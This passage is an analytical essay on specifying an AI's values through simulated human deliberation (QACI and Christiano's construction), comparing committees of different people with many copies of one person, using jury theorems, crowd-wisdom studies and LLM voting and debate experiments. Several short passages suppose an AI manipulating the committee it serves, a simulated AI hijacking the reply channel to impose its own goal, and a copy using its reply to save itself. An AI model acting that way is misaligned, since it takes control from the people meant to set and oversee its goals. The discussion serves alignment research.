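Seating everyone around one computer avoids nearly all of this. It needs only one pointer, so its chance of success is 95% however many people are in the room. But if the search finds the wrong file, the whole committee is lost, a risk that several pointers can protect against.

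### A larger world to predict

A committee also gives the AI more to work out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that a system serving a committee may need to model how the members deliberate as well as what each of them prefers. Researchers might fit an existing model of several interacting agents to the committee's observed behaviour, or treat the discussion as a negotiation between people with different goals. It could be easier to start with how a committee accepts and rejects risks than with deliberation in general.

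For an AI at an early stage, the extra difficulty of predicting a group rather than one person may not matter much. It can guess that five decent people would object to torture about as safely as it can guess that one would. Predicting how they would settle a subtle question about population ethics is much harder, but the AI can leave such questions until it is more capable.

The same survey warns that a model of a committee's deliberations could make it easier to manipulate the committee's judgement, deliberately or by accident. One research direction it lists is keeping a committee's deliberations private from the AI that serves the committee. A living committee that advised a running AI would need this privacy more than QACI's deliberators, who finish their week before the AI starts.

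The surrounding world is a more serious problem, because QACI's deliberators share their interval with everybody else on Earth. The reader who suggested recruiting the alignment community also imagined what might happen over millions of repetitions. In one, a truck hits the user while she is out for a walk. In another, she drops a coffee cup on the keyboard and the AI adopts the resulting gibberish as its goal. A committee copes well with such accidents, since four people can finish the work without the fifth, and one of them would presumably check the reply before sending it.

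A committee does much less to help with the reader's worst case, in which somebody in the simulated world builds a dangerous AI during the interval. That AI realizes it is in a simulation, takes over the reply channel and sends back its own goal. If the members share a world, they are all exposed to the same AI. If they are in separate altered worlds, each world still has the same laboratories, which could build such an AI.

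Leake's partial defence is that the formula gives priority to the reply nearest in time. This should favour the human's answer over anything from an AI that appears later, but it cannot help if the AI appears before the human replies. Leake also told the reader that a thousand versions of the user could check one another, then conceded that such an AI could hack them too. The dialogue lists protection against an AI launched inside the interval as one of the problems still to solve.

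Lengthening the interval looks more dangerous than adding members. If the chance that somebody launches a dangerous AI were a steady 0.1% per week, a six-month interval would carry a risk of about 2.6%. The real risk would probably rise faster than that, because AI would keep progressing during those months. Rerunning a single week many times seems much safer if nobody is close to building a dangerous AI when that week begins. Every run starts on the same date, with the same projects at the same stage, so very few of the runs should contain such an AI. The drawback is that the committee's members have to start again from their notes each time.

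Adding members also adds risk, because more people learn what is going on. Anyone who opens the file and finds a question can infer that her world is hypothetical and that only the reply matters, and she may then take risks that she would never take otherwise. Leake thinks that some people understand the situation well enough to act correctly even after realizing this. The designers might find five such people, but the whole alignment community is less likely to qualify, particularly since some of its members work for the companies that are building powerful AI.

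A detailed simulation would also contain billions of bystanders. When the reader asked what would happen to the simulated users after the AI had finished with them, Leake replied that the AI could store them, or recompute them later, so they could live on in a good world. Leake was also willing to lose simulated copies of Leake for a better chance of saving the real world. Committee members could volunteer on the same terms, but the bystanders would have no say, and longer intervals would involve them for longer.

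Christiano's construction contains no other people or laboratories unless the deliberators create them, so a dangerous AI could appear there only if somebody at the computer wrote one or ran a simulation that produced one. A larger group has more people who could make that mistake, but somebody else may be watching when it happens.

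## The case for many copies of one person

The formula needs only one pointer for a thousand copies of one person, because once it has located her, it can refer to her as many times as the deliberation requires. A committee needs a pointer for each member unless they share a room, and even then the members have to find out whether they can trust one another. Because copies start out identical, each knows the others as well as she knows herself. The designers also have to vet only one person, and the AI has to understand only one mind.

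Copies can also divide the work. One could study animal minds while another works on population ethics and a third only looks for mistakes. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, lists reduced coordination problems among the advantages of emulated people. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Shulman On Superorgs* that emulated copies can agree to the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. The week before the deliberation, the user could decide who will do what, how long each copy will work and who will break a tie, and every copy would remember having agreed.

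### How QACI repeats one person

QACI already depends on copies, because the user can reply with a formula that calls the same interval again. Each call, written QACI(q), stands for her reply to the question q. Her first reply might be QACI("Here are my notes so far ..."), and the copy who receives those notes can add to them and pass them on in the same way. Leake has compared this to sending messages to one's past self at a fixed moment.

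The formula can include mathematics as well as notes. She could ask whether a mathematical statement is true and have the formula insert the answer into the next question. Nobody has to carry out the calculation, so it can be as long as she likes. Leake describes this as access to a mathematical oracle, and it gives the copies something close to the unlimited computer in Christiano's construction.

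A single chain of copies is fragile, however. If there is a 0.1% chance each week that something prevents her from replying properly, a chain of 1,000 weeks would reach its end only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and she may need far more than 1,000.

Leake proposes arranging the calls in a network, or graph, so that several copies work side by side at each stage and later copies can do without a failed answer. With three copies at each stage, a stage fails only if all three fail, and the chance of that is one in a billion if their failures are independent. The chance that any of the 1,000 stages fails is then about one in a million.

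The graph must not contain loops, so an answer can depend on other answers but never on itself. Otherwise a copy could reply with "the opposite of whatever I reply to this question", and the formula would have no value. Within that limit, the user chooses the graph's shape as she goes. Each copy can call one more copy or a hundred, or define a different way of deliberating. The designers don't have to guess how much reflection the problem needs, but a copy who makes a poor choice early can misdirect the copies that follow.

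### A thousand versions of the question

Asking several copies exactly the same question may achieve nothing. Leake has described the process as deterministic, in which case copies who read the same words in the same week will all have the same accident, such as being hit by a truck. To deal with such accidents, Leake suggested putting 1,000 slight variations of the question to 1,000 copies. A small change in the wording could alter when a copy goes for a walk, so an accident that happens to one copy probably won't happen to most of the others. A filter, perhaps a neural network, would then remove missing and garbled answers and pass the rest to the next stage.

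This arrangement still relies on very few copies at the start, because someone has to receive the opening question and set up the thousand calls. That is probably a minor weakness. The user has to understand the scheme beforehand anyway, so she can prepare the formula in advance and paste it into her reply within a minute of opening the file. The final stage needs more care, since no later copy will check it. A fixed rule for combining the last thousand answers would be safer than having one copy combine them by hand, because then a small accident, such as a spilled coffee, could again determine the AI's goal.

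The filter should also do as little as possible. An empty file or a page of random letters is fairly easy to recognize, but a filter that selected the best answers would need a standard for good moral reasoning, which the copies are there to work out.

### Mistakes that every copy makes

Using many copies of one person protects against problems that vary from copy to copy, such as accidents, mistakes in an argument, a bad night's sleep or a short-lived enthusiasm. Averaging one person's repeated guesses tends to improve them, though usually by less than averaging in another person's guess.

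Using many copies does not correct a flaw that she has every week. Suppose she has never doubted that only human beings matter morally. None of the thousand copies is likely to question this at the first stage, and the copies at the second stage will read a thousand reports that assume it. They may even treat the agreement as evidence that it is true. If there is a 20% chance that she has such a blind spot, the chance is still 20% with a thousand copies, because every copy has it if she does.

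The user's limited ability is a similar issue. One reader of Leake's proposal questioned whether the user would solve the problem even with unlimited time. Another replied that with enough attempts some copy would find a decent answer, as long as a mind of human ability can solve the problem at all. But a later copy would still have to pick out the good answer from millions of bad ones, and she may not recognize it if the reasoning is beyond her.

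An idea that spreads through the copies is a different danger, because it can start with a single accident. Each copy decides which notes to pass on, so over many stages the notes that survive are the ones she finds most worth repeating. She may repeat an idea because it is true, or because it flatters or frightens her. The graph will deliver the idea to all the copies. If it wins over one, it will probably win over most of the others, whereas an idea that captivates one member of a committee may not interest another.

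In Leake's dialogue, one character asks about both "weird memetic selection effects" and the truck, but the answer covers only the truck. In a separate exchange with a reader, Leake conceded that "weird memes could take over the graph" and wrote "i don't have an answer to that", except that it seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

That judgement is easier to accept for a short graph than for a very long one. Each copy starts afresh and has only a week, so no single copy can develop an obsession that takes months to form. But a seductive idea would have millions of chances to appear across millions of copies, and they could build up to it gradually through their notes. The user could reduce the risk by dividing the graph into branches that exchange nothing until late in the process. An idea that took over one branch would then show up as a disagreement with the others,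 unless it was so attractive to her that every branch arrived at it independently.

### Making the copies differ

Giving the copies different roles is one way to make their mistakes less alike. Salamon describes restarting an emulated person from a saved state, testing her repeatedly and placing her in a carefully chosen role, so that the whole system behaves more predictably than individuals do. Salamon illustrates this with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch every inmate, and acknowledges that moral objections might prevent anyone from building such a system. In a milder version, a parliament of copies could have one copy defend a theory, another attack it and a third check whether they are answering each other's arguments.

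At first, the attacker would only be playing a part and would probably overlook the same objections as the defender. After ten years of looking for objections, she might be much better at finding them, partly because she had come to believe them. She would then be a more useful critic, but the other copies could no longer assume that she shared their values. They would have to decide whether she had learned something or had grown attached to her side.

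Giving the copies different things to read has the same effect, and it also allows an experiment that a committee can't run. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, although it contains no false statements or bad logic. The user could give it to a hundred copies and withhold it from another hundred. Since the two groups were identical beforehand, any consistent difference between them would be due to the novel. When a committee member changes her mind after reading a novel, nobody can be sure what she would have thought without it.

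The experiment would not reveal whether the change was an improvement, because the readers would say that the novel had shown them a better way to live, while the copies who had not read it would say that the readers had been brainwashed. The copies could test some forms of persuasion further. For example, a gifted speaker could argue for a conclusion in front of one group and against it in front of another. If the speaker convinced both groups, the copies would have good reason to discount the speeches.

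But this test would also count against attachments that most people consider healthy. For example, someone who loves her home town would have loved a different town if she had grown up there. The test would also miss a harmful idea that persuades people only because of its particular content, since the opposite idea would convince nobody.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes similar experiments with an economic purpose. An organization could teach thousands or millions of copies of a worker by different methods, test them all, and use the best performers as templates for the next generation. This works when performance is easy to measure, but a parliament of copies has no agreed test for which of them has become the best moral philosopher. If it used its current opinions as the test, it would select copies who already agreed with it.

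The copies could also reflect for different lengths of time, so that the user could compare the conclusions reached after ten, a hundred and a thousand stages. If the conclusions stopped changing, that would be mildly reassuring. If they kept moving in one direction, the copies who had reflected least could examine the trend before anyone acted on it.

How different the copies can become depends on the specification. In Christiano's construction, they could live apart for centuries. In QACI, every copy has the same week, so nearly all the differences must come from what she finds in the file. Instead of spending ten years as an attacker, she can only read the notes of one who had the equivalent of ten years. This should keep her values closer to the original's but also leave more of her original blind spots in place.

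### Copies that return to the same starting point

Shulman studied what a "superorganism" could do, meaning a group of copies willing to give up their own lives for shared aims. Its managers could save an emulated worker while she was alert and rested, start a fresh copy from that save for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. For tasks of less than about an hour, this might multiply productivity several times, because no worker would be tired or bored.

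The same procedure keeps values stable. Copies that have different experiences may come to want different things, but members of a superorganism could agree to be deleted before this happened. Managers could also test the saved version's loyalties exhaustively, since every new copy would start with the same loyalties. QACI resets its user in much the same way, so her values can drift only through the notes that one copy leaves for another.

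Resetting copies preserves bad values as well as good ones. Shulman notes that rulers could fill an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies of one loyal person, and use them to uphold a liberal constitution or to impose permanent totalitarianism. A parliament of copies would likewise preserve its founder's prejudices. It might also lose moral insights that are hard to put in writing. For example, a person who has cared for a dying parent may understand something that a copy would not learn by reading her account.

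A less rigid arrangement would let some growth become permanent. For work that outlasts the worker's best state, Shulman suggests saving a new version of her after she has learned what she needs. Deliberators in Christiano's construction could similarly let one copy live for ten years, examine how she had changed and, if they approved, make her the starting point for later copies. They would have to be careful about what they approved, because every later copy would inherit a mistake.

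The arrangement also depends on the copies accepting that they are temporary. A copy who badly wanted to survive might use her reply to save herself instead of answering the question. Such acceptance is less unusual than it may sound. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

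Choosing someone for this attitude could bias the result, though. A person who thinks deleting a copy of herself is no worse than forgetting an evening might also care too little about the deaths of people who don't share that view. Shulman gives an extreme example in which two powers can destroy each other, and whichever strikes first will lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but superorganisms could replace their members quickly, so for them it would be no worse than a normal day's deletions. The designers would not want someone who reasons this way about her own copies to reason the same way about everyone else.

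Hanson doubts that shared values help as much as Shulman supposes. Creatures that want exactly the same thing can still coordinate badly, for instance by misunderstanding one another or duplicating work. Organizations and species tend to share values closely on a small scale and much less on a large one, and finding and correcting these differences may take many resources. Contracts and property rights already achieve much of what Shulman hopes loyalty will achieve.

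Another difficulty, Hanson argues, is that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that has everything they learned. The copy who is best on average may be much worse at each task than the copy who specialized in it. In a parliament of copies, the one who studied animal minds and the one who studied population ethics would have to explain their work to each other, as two colleagues would.

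Some of these drawbacks matter less here than they would in an economy. Hanson and Shulman were discussing groups that compete for resources, where a slow or wasteful group could go out of business. Hypothetical deliberators have no competitors, so they can do the same work twice without that risk. Hanson also accepts that copies of one intensely trained worker would agree on values more easily. His objection is strongest against a large population of copies who have lived apart for a long time, but those copies are also the most likely to notice one another's mistakes.

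### When the copies reach different conclusions

Long reflection may lead copies of the same person to want incompatible things. One philosopher imagines meeting a future self with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. The future self can't explain why in terms the present self would understand, but insists that it would be a terrible mistake for the present self to choose a world of happy puppies instead. A parliament of copies might contain thousands of such future selves, each with a different plan that the original person couldn't understand.

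More information might not settle the copies' disagreement, because they may all know the same facts and still have different priorities. Asking each copy whether her own reflection went well doesn't help either. Her approval is weak evidence that it did, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

The user could appoint more copies to check the work, but there is no obvious point at which to stop. The same philosopher considers a rule under which ten copies think for a thousand years, and another ten, who have also thought about it for a thousand years, must approve each step of their reasoning. A hundred copies and a billion years would seem better, as would another group to check the checkers. Whoever writes the formal specification still has to choose a number, and the choice could affect the result.

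The copies might still agree about what to avoid. Hardly any plausible future version of a person would want to turn the universe into helium or spend eternity eating bricks. If nearly all the copies reject a plan, the AI has a good reason not to carry it out, even if they can't agree on an alternative. This resembles the rule in CEV that the AI acts only where people's wishes converge.

How far the user should let her copies depart from her present values depends partly on how sure she is of those values. A reader of the philosopher's essay argued that someone with few firm convictions risks little by following her reflection wherever it leads. Someone with strong commitments may lose what she cares about most, so she has reason to choose a more cautious process. A designer who picks a person for her firm and decent values should therefore expect her to limit her copies closely.

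A cautious process could present the conclusions of each stage to a fresh copy and stop when she can no longer follow the reasons for them. The philosopher's confidence follows a similar pattern, staying high for future selves who are still recognizable and weakening as they become stranger. This would be simple to arrange in QACI, because every call already produces a fresh copy. The process would rule out any insight that takes her more than a week to understand, and a clear but bad argument could still persuade her. If fresh copies found several incompatible conclusions equally convincing, counting the supporters of each would not help much, because those numbers would depend on how many copies she had decided to make.

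## How much accuracy do additional minds add?

A majority among different people can be better evidence than a majority among copies of one person. The classic argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who calculated in 1785 how often a jury reaches the right verdict.

Suppose that n people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and that n is odd so they cannot tie. Each person has the same probability p of being right, and whether one person is right is independent of whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right is then

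P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly k people are right. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is greater than 1/2, P(n) increases with the size of the group and approaches 1.

| Members | Majority is right if p = 0.6 | Majority is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
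| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When each person is more likely to be wrong than right, adding people makes the group less accurate. This is a serious possibility for moral questions. If one ancient Roman in ten would have condemned slavery after long reflection, a specification that pointed at a random Roman would have had a 10% chance of getting slavery right. Taking the majority view of five random Romans would have lowered that chance to less than 1%.

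People who are right about most questions may still do badly on a particular kind, such as one where the evidence misleads everybody, and this limits how much a larger group can help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. Suppose 80% of questions are easy and 20% are misleading, and each person is right 70% of the time on the easy ones and 30% of the time on the misleading ones. One person then gets 62% of all questions right, and a majority of eleven gets about 75%. No group, however large, can get more than 80%, because a huge group is almost certain to be wrong about the misleading questions.

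Differences in ability also matter. If one person is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the group would do better to let the first person decide. This favours a single deliberator if the designers can identify the most accurate person.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Independence is even harder to achieve. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but voters who have never met may still have read the same misleading report, learned the same concepts at school or sat in the same overheated room. If one is wrong, the others are then more likely to be wrong too.

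The effect is easiest to calculate when judges give numbers instead of votes, as Christiano's deliberator does when she submits a score. Suppose that each judge's errors average out to zero over many questions and have variance s², which is then the judge's average squared error. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the sum of n judges' errors contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

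s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The second term shrinks as the group grows, but the first stays constant. So n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, a formula that *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) also derives for votes. As n increases, this approaches 1/r.

| Error correlation r | 5 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth | Unlimited judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
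| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Nobody has measured r for moral reflection. It is almost certainly higher among copies of one person than among different people, because the copies also share her history and temperament. If r were 0.8 for copies, a committee of five different people would be more accurate than any number of copies, as long as r among the five was below 0.75.

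This comparison assumes that everyone has the same s². Suppose a typical committee member's errors have a variance of 1, and the designers find someone whose errors have a variance of 0.5. She alone would be slightly more accurate than the average of five typical members with a correlation of 0.4, which has a variance of 0.52. Averaging many copies of her, with a correlation of 0.8, would reduce the variance to 0.4. So an exceptional person could make up for a lack of variety, but the designers would have to know that she was exceptional at answering these questions without having the answers themselves.

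The correlation between pairs also doesn't determine how often all the members are wrong together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. All three might be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never, and the correlation between every pair would be zero in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 AI models in one test failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the share that their pairwise correlations predicted. These shared failures are the most worrying for a value specification, because a vote can't select the correct answer when every member is wrong.

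### Asking the same person again

Psychologists can't copy a person, but they can ask someone the same question twice. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess without having warned the participants, half of them immediately and half three weeks later.

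Vul and Pashler found that the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The average had about 6.5% less error than the first guess when the second came immediately, and about 16% less when it came three weeks later. They estimated that asking yourself again immediately helps about a tenth as much as asking someone else, and that waiting three weeks raises this to about a third. A later replication did not find that waiting increased the benefit.

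A Dutch casino chain then provided a much larger test. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors to Holland Casino could guess how many small objects were in a large container, with a prize of €100,000 for the closest guess. The competitions produced about 1.2 million guesses, and each year around 60,000 people guessed more than once. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) used these data to estimate that averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one person is as accurate as averaging the guesses of 1.6 to 2.1 different people. Part of this gain came from players getting better with practice, and without that effect the range fell to 1.46 to 1.57.

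The explanation divides each error into three parts:

error = μ + u + v.

Here μ is the error the whole crowd shares, u is the person's own lasting bias, and v is the noise in a particular guess. Averaging one person's guesses removes only v, while averaging different people's guesses also removes u but leaves μ.

If u has variance τ² and v has variance σ², unlimited guesses by one person are worth 1 + σ²/τ² people. This is the 1/r of the earlier formula, with r measured around the crowd's average instead of the truth. The casino results imply that r was between about 0.64 and 0.68, so the variance of people's lasting biases was roughly twice that of their momentary noise. r would be higher if measured against the truth, because all of a person's guesses also contain the crowd's error.

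That shared error could be large. After a correction for how people guess large numbers, the crowd's average was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. More than 160,000 people took part in 2015, and their combined estimate was only about as good as the middle individual guess. A committee drawn from all of humanity could be wrong in the same way about something that humans generally misjudge.

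Averaging two guesses from the same person helped more when the guesses were further apart in time. It reduced the squared error by 16–18% when the guesses were submitted together, and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. As the delay grew, the correlation between the two guesses fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5, then levelled off. People chose when to guess again, so some of this may reflect differences between patient and impatient players. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that even with endless delays between guesses, averaging one person's guesses would be no more accurate than averaging guesses from two people.

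QACI's copies share a single week, so they resemble players who submit several guesses at once. Christiano's construction allows copies to live apart for centuries, and their errors might become less alike than those of a casino visitor who returns after a month. But people can differ in more ways in their moral outlook than in their guesses about a glass of casino chips. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect that when there are more sources of personal bias, averaging one person's guesses is even less useful compared with averaging different people's.

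### Diversity and ability

A group can be more accurate than its members through averaging, and also because one person may be able to continue where another is stuck. Lu Hong and Scott Page based a theorem on this second idea in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004).

In Hong and Page's model, each possible solution has a value, and a problem solver moves from one solution to better ones until she can find no improvement. The next member of the group starts where she stopped, and they continue until none of them can improve the solution. Hong and Page assumed that no single solver always finds the best solution, and that for every inferior solution the pool contains somebody who can improve on it. They proved that, with a large enough pool and group, a randomly selected group will outperform a group of the individually best solvers.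 In one of their simulations, random groups of ten reached solutions worth about 94.5 out of 100, compared with 92.6 for the ten best solvers.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson identified an error in Hong and Page's theorem as stated and argued that the corrected version is trivial. The pool in the proof contains many copies of each solver, so the "best" group consists of copies of the single best solver, which all get stuck at the same places. Hong and Page assumed that for each such place some solver can continue, and the random group is large enough to include those solvers. Thompson attributed the simulation's result to randomness in the search, not to diversity.

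Her criticism seems right, and it leaves the theorem giving little support to the claim that ordinary people outperform experts. It matters less for the choice between a committee and a parliament of copies, because the trivial part of the theorem is the relevant part there. Identical copies of an excellent thinker all stop where the original would have stopped. We can't learn from the theorem whether a particular committee includes anyone who could take that thinker further, because that depends on the committee's members.

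The model also assumes that everyone recognizes an improvement. If a utilitarian takes over from a devout Catholic, she may consider his best solution worse than the one he started from, and he may want to undo whatever she does next. They can help each other only where they agree on what counts as progress, such as finding a contradiction or getting a fact right.

### Votes and debates among AI models

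AI language models allow a more direct test of copies. Researchers can run the same model several times on the same question, and the copies may give different answers because the model chooses its words partly at random. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) gave seven sets of questions to five copies of a small model. A single copy answered 72% correctly on average, and a majority vote among the five raised this to 77%. When the copies debated, reading one another's answers and revising their own before voting, they scored between 66% and 74%, depending on the format. With a second small model, the vote scored 72% and debate scored at most 70%.

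The benefit of voting depended heavily on the task. In arithmetic, voting raised the first model's score from 81% to 99%, because the copies made different slips. It raised the score only from 48% to 49% on the task closest to a value judgement, which tested whether the model agreed with human preferences between answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's most likely answer to a question is wrong, more votes only reinforce it. This supports the expectation that copies catch one another's slips but not a flaw they all share.

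Choi and colleagues also proved that, in a simple model of debate, talking does not raise a copy's expected accuracy. Each copy's opinion is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. If 60% of the balls are the colour of the right answer, the copy gives that answer 60% of the time. When it hears another copy's answer, it adds a ball of that colour. If the other copies are also right 60% of the time, then on average 60% of the new balls are the right colour, so the expected share stays at 60%, although the actual share can rise or fall in a particular debate.

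This proof leaves out the main benefit people hope for from debate, that participants will recognize a better argument when they hear one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the proof with a theorem by Hu and colleagues showing that, under different assumptions, debate can improve on the initial vote. Choi and colleagues measured how much such recognition would help by making any copy that reached the correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy rose to about 83%, but the researchers could apply this rule only because they already knew the answers.

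Debate looks a little better in later experiments, though not better than giving each copy time to reconsider alone. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a vote among copies was right on 76.2% of 4,900 questions. This rose to 77.35% whether the copies had read one another's reasoning or only reviewed their own. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three copies at a time and found that debate improved on the first vote by about one percentage point or less. Debate also made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than separate reflection did. In longer debates, the three copies were worth little more than one independent opinion.

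Giving copies different roles may help somewhat. When Choi and colleagues told copies to answer medical questions as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician or a programmer, the copies answered 84% correctly by debating and 82% by voting. But on mathematical word problems, copies with assigned roles did worse by debating than by voting.

Differences between the minds themselves seem to matter more. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into a simulated chat room, where they exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, reviewed scientific papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast World Cup results. In all four tasks, the answer they agreed on was more accurate than the average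 of their first answers. Groups of copies of a single model gained nothing from talking. This is the clearest experimental support for preferring a committee of different minds to copies of one, although the models were small and every task had an answer the researchers could check.

But minds that look different can make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more like them could never raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

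The members of a group can also know much more between them than their majority vote shows. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of fifteen models answered correctly. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so a correct minority was hard to distinguish from a mistaken one.

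Choosing the most capable members may make this problem worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Human experts might also make similar errors because they have read the same books and learned the same methods. The five best moral philosophers could therefore be less varied than five good thinkers from different fields.

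People seem to be more varied than current models. Kohli estimated that ten human judges on the same kind of task were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies that their errors had a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. At that level, a committee of five would be equivalent to three or four independent people. The estimate probably overstates how independent people are, though, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so any mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

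### Accurate about what?

All of the results above depend on questions having right answers. Jury theorems need a standard of correctness that does not depend on who votes or how they reach a decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this standard does not have to be a moral truth independent of people. A society could have constructed it, as long as it did so before the vote.

Under indirect normativity, designers may define the right goal as whatever the deliberating body concludes. Any body they choose is then right by definition, and adding members cannot make it more accurate. Designers who prefer a committee for its accuracy must therefore have some other standard of correctness in mind.

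If some moral views are true whatever anyone thinks, the jury theorem applies, but nobody can check whether people are right more than half the time about the questions that matter. The designers could test candidates on questions with uncontroversial answers, such as whether torture for fun is wrong, but good results would be little evidence that the same candidates can be trusted on population ethics. Like the Romans, the candidates might be wrong more than half the time on such questions, and a larger group would then do worse.

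The standard could instead be what the people in the extrapolation base would want after reflection. The deliberators are then like a sample in an opinion poll. One person's peculiarities count as errors, which copies of her would repeat and a varied committee would partly cancel out. But a bias that everybody keeps even after reflection no longer counts as an error, just as the casino crowd of 2015 would have been right about the glass if the crowd's own answer were the standard.

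A designer might also want only the considered values of one particular person. In that case, her peculiarities are part of the right answer, and other people's views would only introduce errors. Copies of her would be ideal by this standard, though they can be nearly useless by another, because they remove the slips and moods she would not endorse and leave everything else in place.

Suppose none of these standards is available, perhaps because there are no moral truths and people would still disagree about whose reflection should count. The formulas then describe how much the AI's goal would vary if the designers repeated the whole procedure, including their choice of people. In the casino, who is guessing contributes 2 units of variance and the moment of the guess contributes 1. With the same proportions, the AI's goal has a variance of 3 if the designers use one randomly chosen person.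 Unlimited copies of that person reduce it to 2, two different people to 1.5, and five to 0.6. Copies therefore make the result depend less on what happens to the person during deliberation, but only a group of different people makes it depend less on whom the designers happen to choose.

This kind of stability is useful even without a standard of correctness. An AI that has to guess what its deliberators would conclude can guess better if the conclusion doesn't depend on someone's mood or a minor accident. This is also a reason for the redundancy in QACI. Stability also makes extreme results rarer, such as a sadist gaining control, and people can want that without agreeing on the best outcome.

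However, a procedure that makes extreme results rare also excludes some that later generations might have welcomed. A Roman who condemned slavery was as unusual as many fanatics, and a committee of five would have outvoted either. Unless the designers have a standard of correctness, they cannot even try to estimate which kind of outlier is more common, and their preference for the committee depends on how much they fear an unusual result.

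## What discussion does to a group's judgement

The formulas for averages and majorities treat each member's opinion as fixed before anyone counts it. When committee members talk before the count, their opinions change, and experiments have found that they often shift in a predictable direction. For a value specification, such a shift is worse than random error because adding members does not cancel it out.

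### Groups that start out agreeing

Group polarization is the tendency of discussion to move a group further in the direction its members already leaned. One cause is the exchange of arguments. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes three people who must choose between options A and B. Seven equally convincing facts support A and four support B. All three know the four facts for B and the same four facts for A, and each knows one more fact for A that the others don't. Each person therefore starts with five facts for A and four for B, and slightly prefers A. After they share everything they know, each has seven facts for A and four for B, and strongly prefers A.

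Nobody in this example reasoned badly, since the evidence for A was stronger than any of them had realized. But the same process misleads a group whose facts are a one-sided sample of the evidence. People who lean the same way have often read the same authors, so they can give one another many new reasons for their view and hardly any against it.

People also compare themselves with the rest of the group. Someone who thinks of herself as unusually concerned about animals may discover that her colleagues are just as concerned, and take a more extreme position to stay ahead of them. This shift doesn't require new arguments, so it can continue after the group has run out of them.

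*Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) reports the largest experiment on the subject, in which over 3,000 people eligible for jury service formed more than 500 mock juries. Jurors gave their own judgements of how much a defendant should pay, then discussed the case and agreed on a verdict. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had favoured before the discussion. In 27% of the juries, the award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had initially given.

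This differs a little from polarization, because the awards generally rose instead of moving away from the middle in both directions. Schkade and his co-authors attribute the rise to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award have a built-in advantage over arguments for a lower one. A juror can say that a large company won't notice a small award, but it is harder to explain why a particular award is too large.

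Moral discussions may have similar asymmetries. A deliberator who wants to fill the universe with as many happy people as possible can cite a very large number. A colleague who feels that something would be lost may not be able to say what, and she could lose the argument every time, even if she is right.

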